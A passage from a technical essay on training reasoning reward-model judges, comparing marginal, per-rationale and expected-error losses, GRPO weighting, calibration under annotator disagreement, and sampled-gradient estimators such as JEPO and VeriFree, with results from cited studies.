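For each z, the bracket is the negative gradient of the joint loss with z as the supplied rationale. So a gradient step on the marginal loss is, on average, a step of supervised fine-tuning on the rationales that the judge writes when it reaches the labelled verdict. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this identity for training on correct outputs only. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves it for any model that writes hidden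 reasoning before a checkable answer, and *RL2ML* (2026) builds on it for finite numbers of samples.

The gradient of the expected-error loss is −∇P, so

∇ marginal loss = ∇ expected-error loss / P(y*|x).

On a single comparison, the marginal loss and the expected-error loss therefore pull the judge's weights in exactly the same direction.

The per-rationale log loss usually pulls in a different one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set out its gradient, which for a judge is

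∇ per-rationale log loss = −E_{z ~ p(z|x)} [log p_z ∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p_z].

The first term uses the log of the verdict probability as a reward for the rationale. The second term raises the probability of the labelled verdict after every rationale the judge writes, including those that support the other response.

Suppose training can adjust three numbers for Judge 1: the log-odds of writing the first rationale instead of the second, and the log-odds of the right verdict after each rationale. The table shows how fast each loss falls as each number rises.

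| | Expected-error loss | Marginal loss | Per-rationale log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rationale more likely | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Right verdict more likely after the first rationale | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Right verdict more likely after the second rationale | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.49 |

The marginal loss mainly changes which rationale Judge 1 writes. It barely changes the verdict after the second rationale, because that rationale has a posterior probability of only 0.02. The per-rationale log loss also makes the first rationale more likely, but it also trains Judge 1 to give the right verdict after reasoning that led it to the wrong one. For Judge 2, the two losses have identical gradients, because the gap between them is at its minimum of zero.

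### How much each comparison counts

Training sums gradients over many comparisons, so the factor 1/P(y*|x) affects how much each comparison contributes. Davis and Recht compare algorithms by the function of P that each one increases. Plain reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer increases P itself. Sampling outputs and fine-tuning on the correct ones increases something close to log P.

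GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for a right-or-wrong reward and a large group is √(P(1 − P)). The average update is therefore

∇P / √(P(1 − P)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √P. The derivation leaves out GRPO's KL penalty, its limit on the size of an update, and the small constant that prevents division by zero. Developers usually describe the division as a way to stabilise training, but it also changes the objective.

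The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies ∇P.

| P(y*\|x) | Expected-error loss | GRPO | Marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.01 |

GRPO and the marginal loss both give extra weight to comparisons that the judge nearly always gets wrong, but GRPO gives less. GRPO also gives the same extra weight to comparisons that the judge nearly always gets right, while the marginal loss gives those almost none.

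The gradient ∇P itself shrinks when P is close to 0 or 1, so these factors do not show the whole effect. If P = σ(s) for a single log-odds s, the gradient with respect to s has magnitude P(1 − P) for the expected-error loss, √(P(1 − P)) for GRPO, and 1 − P for the marginal loss, as in the Bradley-Terry loss. At P = 0.01, these are about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.99. Under the expected-error loss, a comparison that the judge gets wrong 99% of the time therefore produces as small a gradient as one it gets right 99% of the time.

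*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* relates the two losses through the power series of the log:

−log P = (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …

The first term is the expected-error loss, and (1 − P)^k is the probability that k independent runs all fail. At P = 0.95, the first term is 0.050 and the whole sum is 0.051, so the choice of loss makes little difference. At P = 0.01, the first term is 0.99 and the whole sum is 4.6.

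*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows experimentally that this can matter a great deal. On ImageNet classification, where the researchers could compute the log loss exactly, plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress. Their method, which approximates the log loss from samples, came close to training on the exact loss when it had enough samples. On procedurally generated mazes, their method did better with 16 attempts per maze than GRPO did with 128. When they trained language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, their method matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks.

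Judges should benefit less from the marginal loss's factor of 1/P. An untrained classifier with ImageNet's thousand classes is right about one time in a thousand, so its factor starts near 1,000. A judge with two possible verdicts starts near P = 0.5 on most comparisons, where the factor is 2. The factor becomes large only where the judge consistently disagrees with the label. In preference data, unlike in mathematics problems with verified answers, this disagreement may mean that the label is wrong, in which case the marginal loss puts its greatest weight on an error in the dataset.

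Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the log, or GRPO's function, to P itself. If a model is flexible enough to reach P = 1 on every question, all increasing functions of P have the same optimum, though training may approach it differently. They also point out that the log has no natural maximum-likelihood interpretation when a question has many correct answers. This problem doesn't arise for a pairwise judge, because each label is a single verdict. Their argument about a shared optimum assumes that the same question always has the same correct answers, which is often untrue of preference data.

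### When annotators disagree

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer B. Let P now stand for the judge's preference probability for A, whatever the label. Averaged over annotators, the expected-error loss is

0.7(1 − P) + 0.3P = 0.7 − 0.4P,

which is lowest at P = 1. The average marginal loss is

−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P).

Its derivative is zero where 0.7/P = 0.3/(1 − P), which gives P = 0.7. The per-rationale log loss applies the same formula to the verdict probability after each rationale and then averages the results, so it is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.7 after every rationale.

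| Judge's probability for A | Expected-error loss | Marginal loss | Per-rationale log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after every rationale | 0.30 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.98 after 70.8% of rationales, 0.02 after the rest | 0.42 | 0.611 | 1.642 |
| 0.7 after every rationale | 0.42 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

A probabilistic judge is calibrated if annotators prefer A in 70% of the comparisons where the judge gives A a probability of 0.7. The marginal loss rewards calibration of the preference probability, the per-rationale log loss rewards calibration of each run, and the expected-error loss rewards neither.

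GRPO does not reward calibration either, although it gives hard comparisons extra weight. Its factor 1/√(P(1 − P)) is the same for both labels, so it scales the upward pull of the A labels (0.7) and the downward pull of the B labels (0.3) equally, and P rises to 1. Under the marginal loss, the minority label gains weight as its probability falls. At P = 0.9, a B label has weight 10 and an A label 1.11, so the B labels pull harder although there are fewer of them. Using only the first few terms of the power series gives an intermediate result. The optimum is still P = 1 with one or two terms, but about 0.8 with four.

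These optima assume that the data record disagreement between annotators. An averaged label, such as those in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, can favour the same response whether 30% of annotators dissented or none did. If a developer keeps only which response the label favours, every loss here is lowest at P = 1. Many datasets have just one label per comparison, and a judge with enough capacity can memorise it. The marginal loss then produces calibrated probabilities only to the extent that the judge has to treat similar comparisons alike and those comparisons have conflicting labels.

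When 70% of annotators prefer response A, whether the judge should give A a probability of 0.7 or 1 depends on how people will use it. If it has to pick one response, always picking A agrees with 70% of annotators, while sampling A with probability 0.7 agrees with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on average. The other 30% of labels may also be mistakes, for example because annotators misread the prompt, and a judge calibrated to them reproduces the annotators' error rate. In these cases the expected-error loss has the more useful optimum.

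A judge that gives A a calibrated preference probability of 0.7 can still pick A every time by choosing whichever response has a probability above one half. One run is enough for this if the verdict probability is 0.7 after every rationale. If the uncertainty comes instead from different rationales leading to different verdicts, a single run picks B about 30% of the time, and only an average over several runs will reliably favour A. In that case, a developer who can run the judge only once per comparison loses accuracy by training on the marginal loss.

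The argument for 0.7 is that a judge at P = 1 treats a 70–30 split and a 99–1 split the same. The log-odds for A, which could serve as a reward difference in training, are 0.85 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. If the judge doesn't distinguish the two cases, a language model trained on its rewards gains as much from satisfying a bare majority as from an improvement that nearly everyone prefers. A calibrated judge can also refer contested comparisons to a person. These uses seem to justify the extra samples, but a developer who only needs a ranking has little reason to draw them.

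It is also disputed whether each rationale should lead to a probability of 0.7. The judge does not know which annotator produced the label and cannot find out by writing a rationale. A forecaster in that position should not become 98% confident because of which argument it happened to write down, so on this view the per-rationale log loss rightly penalises the judge in the middle row of the table. But a rationale that argues only for A and ends with a 30% chance of B explains the verdict poorly. The marginal loss scores a judge that gives 0.7 after every rationale the same as one that sometimes reasons like the majority and sometimes like the minority, with each verdict following from its rationale. A developer who prefers one of these judges has to add something to the loss.

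Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems fit this account, although each problem has one right answer and no annotators. The table compares two versions of their Llama model, one trained with a right-or-wrong reward and the other with the log probability of the reference answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per answer token, so lower is better.

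| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy when sampling at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
| Log probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |

The log reward did not lower the model's score under greedy decoding, but it lowered the score by nearly seven points when the model sampled its answers, because the model kept some probability on alternatives. But the model was also confidently wrong much less often. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, an earlier method that takes the log of an average over four rationales and so comes closer to the marginal loss. With greedy decoding, they found no strong difference between JEPO and the simpler per-rationale log reward.

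### Judges trained on correct verdicts

The best-known judges trained to reason use the right-or-wrong reward. Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and train with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic comparisons, 17,000 built from real user requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues give +1 and −1 instead. The average of that reward is 2P − 1, so maximising it also minimises the expected error. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune with the joint loss on about 8,700 rationales from stronger models. Both groups report large gains on RewardBench.

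| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 8B | 69.5 | 85.7 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B | 85.8 | 91.4 |

Whitehouse and colleagues can compare their method with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge built from the same starting models and training data. Its developers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two given outputs, here rationales with their verdicts. On PPE, the new judge scored 59.8 to EvalPlanner's 54.1 at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6 to 67.9 at 70 billion. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner scored slightly higher, 93.8 to 93.3.

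They also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. This should make no difference under standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Yet accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, which has 350 comparisons, and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, which has 205. Accuracy on four larger benchmarks changed by 0.1 to 2.6 points. Chance variation between training runs probably explains these changes, so differences of a few points between judges on the two small benchmarks deserve little weight.

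Chen and colleagues' ablations separate the effects of the joint loss and the right-or-wrong reward. Reinforcement learning alone raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 89.5 on RewardBench. Better instructions, which tell the judge to write its own criteria for chat and to solve reasoning problems before judging, brought it to 90.8, and fine-tuning on supplied rationales before reinforcement learning brought it to 91.4. The evidence for how supplied rationales changed the judgments is only a single example, a comparison of two answers about sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without them praised one answer's long list of symptoms, while the judge trained with them noticed that some of the symptoms, such as vision loss, are not typical of the disease.

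They also trained the same model to give its verdict without a rationale. The loss is then −log P(y*|x), because there are no rationales to average over. This model scored 90.9 on RewardBench, almost the same as the full method. On RMB, another benchmark of preference judgments, it scored 65.9, while the full method scored 73.0. Writing a rationale therefore helped much more on RMB than on RewardBench.

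Hong and colleagues also train with GRPO after the joint loss. For labels that record how strongly people preferred a response, the reward is 1 for the exact label and 0.5 for the right direction with the wrong strength. The average reward is therefore halfway between the probability of the exact label and the probability of the right direction.

The effect of rewarding consistency depends on how the reward is defined. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a stricter reward, given only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders. On the checkable part of PPE, it raised the share of comparisons that their 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, instead added a bonus of 1 to each correct output when the majority verdict is right in both orders. Within a group of samples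 for one input, this bonus either doubles every correct reward or changes none of them. They show that dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the bonus almost exactly, so it gave the judge no separate incentive to be consistent.

They studied whether a more accurate judge is also a better source of rewards. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story marked as preferred, and used it to label the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some of these judges to answer immediately, using supervised fine-tuning, and others to write a rationale first, using GRPO. The judges that reasoned agreed with the large model's labels more often at every size.

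Raychev and colleagues also compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons. The untrained judge agreed with 60.0% of the labels. Fine-tuning on rationales from a larger model raised agreement to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own rationales that end in the right answer, reached only 60.7%. By the gradient identity above, STaR starts by descending the marginal loss. But it samples a whole batch of rationales before each round of training, so after the first updates they no longer come from the current judge. STaR's poor result is therefore weak evidence against the marginal loss.

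Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models with online DPO, in which a model repeatedly writes pairs of new responses and learns from the judge's choice between them. The large model rated the results. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced models with higher peak ratings than the judges that reasoned first. The advantage averaged 126 Elo points across all eight settings, and five of the eight differences had 95% intervals above zero. Training the judge for longer did not always help. One reasoning judge produced a better story-writing model after 250 steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

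The result depends heavily on using the large model as the reference, and that model answers without a rationale and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it preferred the writer trained by the immediate judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is close to an even split.

Even if the reversal is real, it does not show that writing a rationale makes a judge a worse source of rewards, because the two kinds of judge also had different losses. The immediate judges were trained with a log loss and the reasoning judges with GRPO's objective. Training a reasoning judge on the marginal loss, with fresh samples at every step, would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the rationale. Raychev and colleagues' experiments with story writers include no such judge, though Feng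 and colleagues compare a likelihood objective with GRPO for pointwise judges.

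## Estimating the loss and its gradient from sampled rationales

A developer can't sum over every rationale a judge might write, so training has to rely on a sample. Suppose the judge writes K rationales z_1, …, z_K for one comparison, each drawn independently from p(z|x). Let p_k be the probability of the labelled verdict y* after rationale z_k. The mean of these verdict probabilities,

p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_K) / K,

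equals P(y*|x) on average. The obvious estimate of the marginal loss is −log p̄, but this is too high on average. Because the log is concave, a p̄ that is too low raises the estimate by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it.

Judge 1 from the earlier sections shows the size of the effect. Call its two equally likely rationales good (verdict probability 0.98) and bad (0.02). With K = 2, both rationales are good a quarter of the time, both are bad a quarter of the time, and otherwise there is one of each. The expected estimate is therefore

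¼(−log 0.98) + ½(−log 0.50) + ¼(−log 0.02) = 1.330,

while the true marginal loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

A second-order expansion of the log around P, short for P(y*|x), gives an approximate formula for the bias:

E[−log p̄] − (−log P) ≈ Var_z(p_z) / (2KP²).

For Judge 1, this is 0.2304 / (2K × 0.25), or about 0.461/K.

| K | Expected estimate | Value predicted by the approximation |
|---|---|---|
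| 1 | 1.966 | 1.154 |
| 2 | 1.330 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| 8 | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| No limit | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The approximation is poor for small K because it assumes that p̄ stays close to P. When Judge 1 writes four rationales, all four are bad one time in sixteen, and p̄ is then 0.02. Those cases contribute 0.245 of the expected estimate of 0.918. The approximation also depends only on the mean and variance of the verdict probabilities, which barely change when the smallest probabilities become much smaller. If the probability after the bad rationale fell from 0.02 to one in ten billion, the level Xu found for losing verdicts, the marginal loss would rise only to 0.713. The approximation would give 0.838 for K = 4, but the expected estimate would be 2.14.

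The same problem arises in variational autoencoders, with other latent variables. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced the K-sample estimate and proved that more samples can only bring its expected value closer to the true log probability. At K = 1, the expected loss is the per-rationale log loss, and as K grows it approaches the marginal loss. K therefore affects what the judge learns as well as how noisy training is. With four rationales per comparison, the loss still penalises disagreement between rationales, and averaging over more comparisons does not remove that penalty.

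### The sampled gradient

The exact gradient of the marginal loss is an average over the rationale posterior, p(z|x,y*), but the judge samples its rationales from p(z|x). To correct for this, one can weight each rationale by the ratio of the two distributions, which is p_z/P by Bayes' rule. P is unknown, so p̄ takes its place. Dividing by K to take the average gives the self-normalised weight

w_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_K).

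The estimated gradient is then

∇ marginal loss ≈ −Σ_k w_k ∇ log p(y*|x,z_k) − Σ_k w_k ∇ log p(z_k|x).

The verdict part, the sum with log p(y*|x,z_k), trains the judge to give the labelled verdict after the rationales it wrote. The rationale part, the sum with log p(z_k|x), trains it to write some rationales more often than others. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the same kind of normalised weights for latent variables in language models generally.

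The verdict part is exactly the gradient of −log p̄ with the sampled rationales held fixed. Differentiating −log p̄ with a machine-learning library gives only this part, because the library treats sampled words as constants. The developer has to add the rationale part by hand as a score-function gradient, with w_k as the reward.

The weights sum to 1, so their mean is 1/K. Subtracting 1/K from each weight in the rationale part leaves that part's average unchanged and makes the rewards relative to the group. If Judge 1 writes three good rationales and one bad one, subtraction changes the weight of each good rationale from 0.331 to +0.081 and that of the bad one from 0.007 to −0.243. If it writes one good rationale and three bad ones, the good one gets +0.692 and each bad one −0.231. A good rationale gets a larger reward when it is rare, which is how the factor 1/P in the exact gradient appears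 within a group of samples.

This gradient estimate is also biased, because it divides by a p̄ computed from the same rationales. Raising the log-odds of Judge 1's good rationale lowers the judge's marginal loss at a rate of 0.48, but the estimated rate averages 0.41 with four sampled rationales and zero with one. A single rationale gets a weight of 1 whether it is good or bad, so the judge learns nothing about which rationales to write.

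The bias has an exact formula if the judge samples its verdicts and the developer counts each as right (1) or wrong (0). Each rationale that led to the right verdict then gets an equal share of the weight, and if there are none, the estimate is zero. As *ANCORA* (2026) notes in a study of self-play on checkable problems, the average of this estimate is the exact gradient times

1 − (1 − P)^K,

the probability of at least one right verdict. With four rationales, the factor is 0.94 when P is 0.5 but only 0.34 when P is 0.1.

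*RL2ML* describes the same estimator as unbiased for a different objective, the power series of the log cut off after K terms. The two descriptions agree because the gradient of the shortened series is ∇P times the geometric sum 1 + (1 − P) + … + (1 − P)^(K−1), which equals [1 − (1 − P)^K]/P. The multiplier on ∇P therefore can't exceed K. At P = 0.01, the exact marginal loss has a multiplier of 100, but with four rationales the average multiplier is only 3.9. Calibration is also worse, as it was for the shortened series in the previous section, but eight sampled verdicts per comparison nearly restore it. With eight, if 70% of annotators prefer response A, the judge's preference probability for A settles at about 0.715.

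### When every sampled rationale favours the wrong verdict

When all four of Judge 1's rationales are bad, each has a verdict probability of 0.02 and a weight of 0.25. The weights would be the same if all four were equally good, because normalising removes the overall level. Subtracting 1/K then makes the rationale part of the gradient zero, so the judge isn't trained to write different rationales. The verdict part keeps its full weight and trains the judge to give the right verdict after reasoning that points to the wrong one.

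With K = 4, the estimated gradient raises the probability of the right verdict after a bad rationale at an average rate of 0.084, more than four times the exact rate of 0.020. Nearly all the excess comes from the one group in sixteen in which every rationale is bad.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such training could teach. A model's reasoning arrives at 7 apples, the reference answer is 6, and a log-probability objective trains the model to write 6 anyway. The paper makes this criticism of methods that give the reference answer the same weight after every piece of reasoning. Self-normalised weights avoid the problem only when the group contains at least one good rationale.

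Drawing more rationales helps on comparisons the judge sometimes gets right. If P is 0.5, the chance that every rationale leads to the wrong verdict falls from 6% with four rationales to 0.4% with eight. If P is 0.1, it falls only from 66% to 43%. Counting sampled verdicts avoids the problem, since the estimate is zero when no verdict is right. A developer who uses verdict probabilities can get a similar result by skipping comparisons where every p_k is below some threshold. This weakens the marginal loss's emphasis on hard comparisons, but many of those in preference data may be mislabelled.

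A threshold also guards against meaningless differences between tiny probabilities. Suppose three rationales give the labelled verdict a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a fourth gives it 10⁻⁸. The fourth gets a weight of 0.97, as if it were a clear success, although all four almost always lead to the wrong verdict.

### Leave-one-out baselines

Suppose every rationale in a group has a verdict probability of 0.98. Without a baseline, a score-function gradient pushes up the probability of each rationale with a reward of 0.98, although none is better than the others. These pushes cancel on average but add noise to each update.

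For the expected-error loss, a leave-one-out baseline compares each rationale with the average of the others in its group:

A_k = p_k − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} p_j.

The baseline for z_k doesn't depend on z_k, so it adds no bias. With three good rationales and one bad one from Judge 1, each good rationale has an advantage of +0.32 and the bad one has −0.96. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does, gives +0.24 and −0.72, which are the same advantages multiplied by the constant (K − 1)/K.

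Dividing the whole-group version by p̄ gives the centred self-normalised weights, apart from the factor 1/K for averaging. With sampled verdicts, *ANCORA* divides by the mean in this way, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Its early, uncontrolled runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between the two. It uses the mean because this matches the log-likelihood gradient. This is weak evidence that the choice of divisor may matter less in practice than the algebra implies.

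### Using the verdict probability instead of a sampled verdict

Zhou and colleagues remove another source of noise with a method they call VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning, and the developer then inserts the reference answer and computes its probability in a single pass, without generating any more text. The estimated gradient is

∇ expected-error loss ≈ −(1/K) Σ_k [A_k ∇ log p(z_k|x) + p_k ∇ log p(y*|x,z_k)].

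The gradient computed from the correct answer's probability has the same average as the gradient from sampled answers scored right or wrong, provided that only one answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher. Sampling an answer can only add noise, because the probability of the correct answer is already known. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove the corresponding result with leave-one-out baselines.

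Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with eight attempts per question. They compared VeriFree with reinforcement learning in which a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model checked the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checker, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checker. The larger model also learned in fewer steps with VeriFree, which they attribute to lower variance. But lower variance may not be the whole explanation, because the checker can make mistakes and the reward used with it also penalised bad formatting and answers of the wrong length. Removing the baseline from VeriFree was a cleaner test, and it lowered the smallest model's final accuracy by more than three points.

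The benefit depends on how uncertain the judge remains after writing its rationale, as it does when estimating the preference probability at test time. For Judge 1, the change lowers the reward's variance of 0.25 by only 0.0196, and a judge as certain as the one Xu measured would gain almost nothing. Most of the noise in training such judges comes from which rationale they sample, and only sampling more rationales or using a better baseline can reduce it.

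### JEPO's multi-sample bound

Tang and colleagues start from the marginal loss, and note that no sampled estimate of its gradient is unbiased. Their method, JEPO, instead minimises the expected K-sample estimate, E[−log p̄], whose gradient can be estimated without bias. The verdict part is the same as before, but the rationale part is different. The reward is log p̄, which all K rationales share, and the baseline for z_k is the log of the mean over the other rationales:

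A_k = log p̄ − log [(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} p_j].

This advantage measures how much rationale k raised or lowered the group's log mean. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) introduced the baseline for latent-variable models in general. With three good rationales and one bad one, each good rationale gets log(0.74/0.66) = +0.11 and the bad one gets log(0.74/0.98) = −0.28. With one good rationale and three bad ones, the good one gets log(0.26/0.02) = +2.56. If all four are bad, every advantage is zero, as with self-normalised weights.

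The table gives the average rate at which each method pushes Judge 1 towards its good rationale. This rate approaches the exact value from below with self-normalised weights and from above with JEPO's gradient.

| K | Self-normalised weights | Gradient of the K-sample bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Exact marginal loss | 0.48 | 0.48 |

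The bound's stronger updates come largely from groups with a single good rationale. If the bad rationales gave the right verdict a probability of one in ten billion, the good one's advantage would be about 21.6, and a few such groups would dominate training. Tang and colleagues therefore divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and 1. This makes training more stable, but the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient.

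Tang and colleagues tested JEPO with Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with short answers. With four attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on test problems as one trained with reinforcement learning and an automatic answer checker. The multi-sample version did better than averaging the log probabilities of four separate attempts. Increasing K from 1 to 8 gave higher training accuracy for the same KL divergence from the starting model, as expected if the tighter bound is a better objective.

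They also varied the weight on the verdict part. A weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best on short answers, while a weight near 1 worked better on proofs. They suspect that larger weights on short answers led the model to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning. A judge's one-letter verdict is much more like a short answer than a proof, so a weight of 1 is probably too high a default.

### Comparing likelihood rewards

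Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these methods under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers, and NuminaProof contains proofs. The training sets range from about 7,000 examples for MATH to about 50,000 for Alpaca and NuminaProof.

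The rewards were a right-or-wrong reward, the probability of the reference answer (as in VeriFree), its log probability, JEPO's group reward, and versions that average the probability or log probability over the tokens of the answer. They also fine-tuned each model to give the reference answer without reasoning first. On the mathematics problems, they used 32 attempts per problem for every reward except JEPO's. Their results for Llama on MATH are in the previous section, and this table covers the other three combinations.

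| Model and dataset | Reward | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy when sampling at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | Right or wrong | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| | Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| | Log probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 28.5% | 16.89 |
| | Probability | 31.8% | 28.5% | 10.28 |
| | Log probability | 32.4% | 18.0% | 2.30 |
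| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Right or wrong | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.85 |
| | Probability | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.28 |
| | Log probability | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.80 |

Greedy accuracy hardly depends on the reward, except for Llama on DeepScaleR, where both likelihood rewards beat the right-or-wrong reward by more than three points. With only two training runs per entry, the smaller differences mean little. The reward has much larger and consistent effects on sampled accuracy and perplexity. The log reward always gives the best perplexity and the worst sampled accuracy. Fine-tuning without reasoning gave greedy accuracies of only 10% to 18% in these settings, so the reasoning clearly mattered.

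They ran JEPO with only four attempts per problem, because its reward depends on the whole group and is harder to compute efficiently for large groups. Its greedy accuracy was similar to that of the simpler log reward, so they concluded that the extra complexity was not worthwhile. However, their other figures do show a difference between the two. The gap columns below give the log probability per answer token after averaging the probabilities over 32 rationales, minus the average of the separate log probabilities.

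| Model and dataset | Sampled accuracy, log reward | Sampled accuracy, JEPO | Gap, log reward | Gap, JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 31.8% | 35.9% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, MATH | 36.4% | 42.6% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 15.6% | 19.2% | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 22.3% | 27.1% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

JEPO left a larger gap and had higher sampled accuracy in all four settings. The theory predicts the larger gap, because JEPO's objective penalises doubt between rationales less. But the log probability after averaging over 32 rationales, which is the quantity JEPO approximates, was equal to or slightly worse than with the simpler log reward.

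### Long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues could not check answers automatically on Alpaca and NuminaProof, so they measured how much probability the models assigned to the reference text. The probability reward did not reliably train the models. On NuminaProof, perplexity stayed at 3.62 for Llama and 3.27 for Qwen. On Alpaca, it improved from 4.04 to 3.66 for Qwen but worsened from 3.85 to 4.84 for Llama.

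The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. At Llama's initial average log-probability per token on NuminaProof, a 100-token proof has a probability of about e^(−129). If the reward is this probability, every rationale gets almost exactly zero, even if one makes the proof thousands of times more likely than another. Using the log-probability as the reward preserves such differences, and it reduced perplexity to between 2.44 and 3.04 in the four settings.

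However, fine-tuning without any reasoning reached the same perplexities. Under the log reward, the models had almost stopped reasoning. Llama's average chain of thought on NuminaProof shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting tokens, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. On Alpaca, the two averages ended at 14 and 17 tokens. On the mathematics problems, the chain of thought also shortened early in training under the log reward but then recovered.

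The reasoning probably got shorter at first because, for a given problem, the untrained models gave the reference answer a higher log probability after shorter reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this correlation by sampling 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems. They could keep the reasoning longer with a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning, but either one made the reference answers less likely. When they fine-tuned a model to answer after its own chains of thought before starting reinforcement learning, its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning without reasoning.

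They cannot fully explain the result, which may depend on the training budget. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on proofs, after training for roughly ten times as long with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

The loss also permits this outcome. *RLP* (2025), a study of reasoning during pretraining, notes that a model can close the gap between the two log losses by ignoring its reasoning or by always writing the same reasoning. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' long-answer experiments with the log reward, averaging over 32 rationales changed the log probability by at most 0.0002, by which time there was very little reasoning left to vary.

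### What carries over to one-token verdicts

All of these experiments concern question answering, and none involved training a judge on preference labels. The failure of probability rewards on long answers should not affect a pairwise judge, because its verdict is a single token whose initial probability is around one half on many comparisons. Averaging over answer tokens also makes no difference when there is only one. The requirement of a single correct answer is awkward in mathematics, where 8/5 and 1.6 are both right, but a label of A or B always meets it.

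The trade-off between perplexity and sampled accuracy probably applies to judges too, because it follows from taking the log and does not depend on the answer's length. A judge trained with a log reward should be confidently wrong less often, but less accurate if a developer samples its verdicts. The developer can avoid much of that loss by reading the verdict probability or taking the more probable letter.

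Multiple-choice questions are the closest available comparison, since their answers are also single letters. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on the same mixed data with either a right-or-wrong reward or a log-probability reward. With greedy decoding, the log-probability reward did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 52.6% to 49.7%, and on MMLU-Pro by 26.3% to 25.1%. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, both rewards averaged about 31.5%. This suggests that the log-probability reward works with one-letter answers, but multiple-choice questions have settled answers, unlike many preference comparisons.

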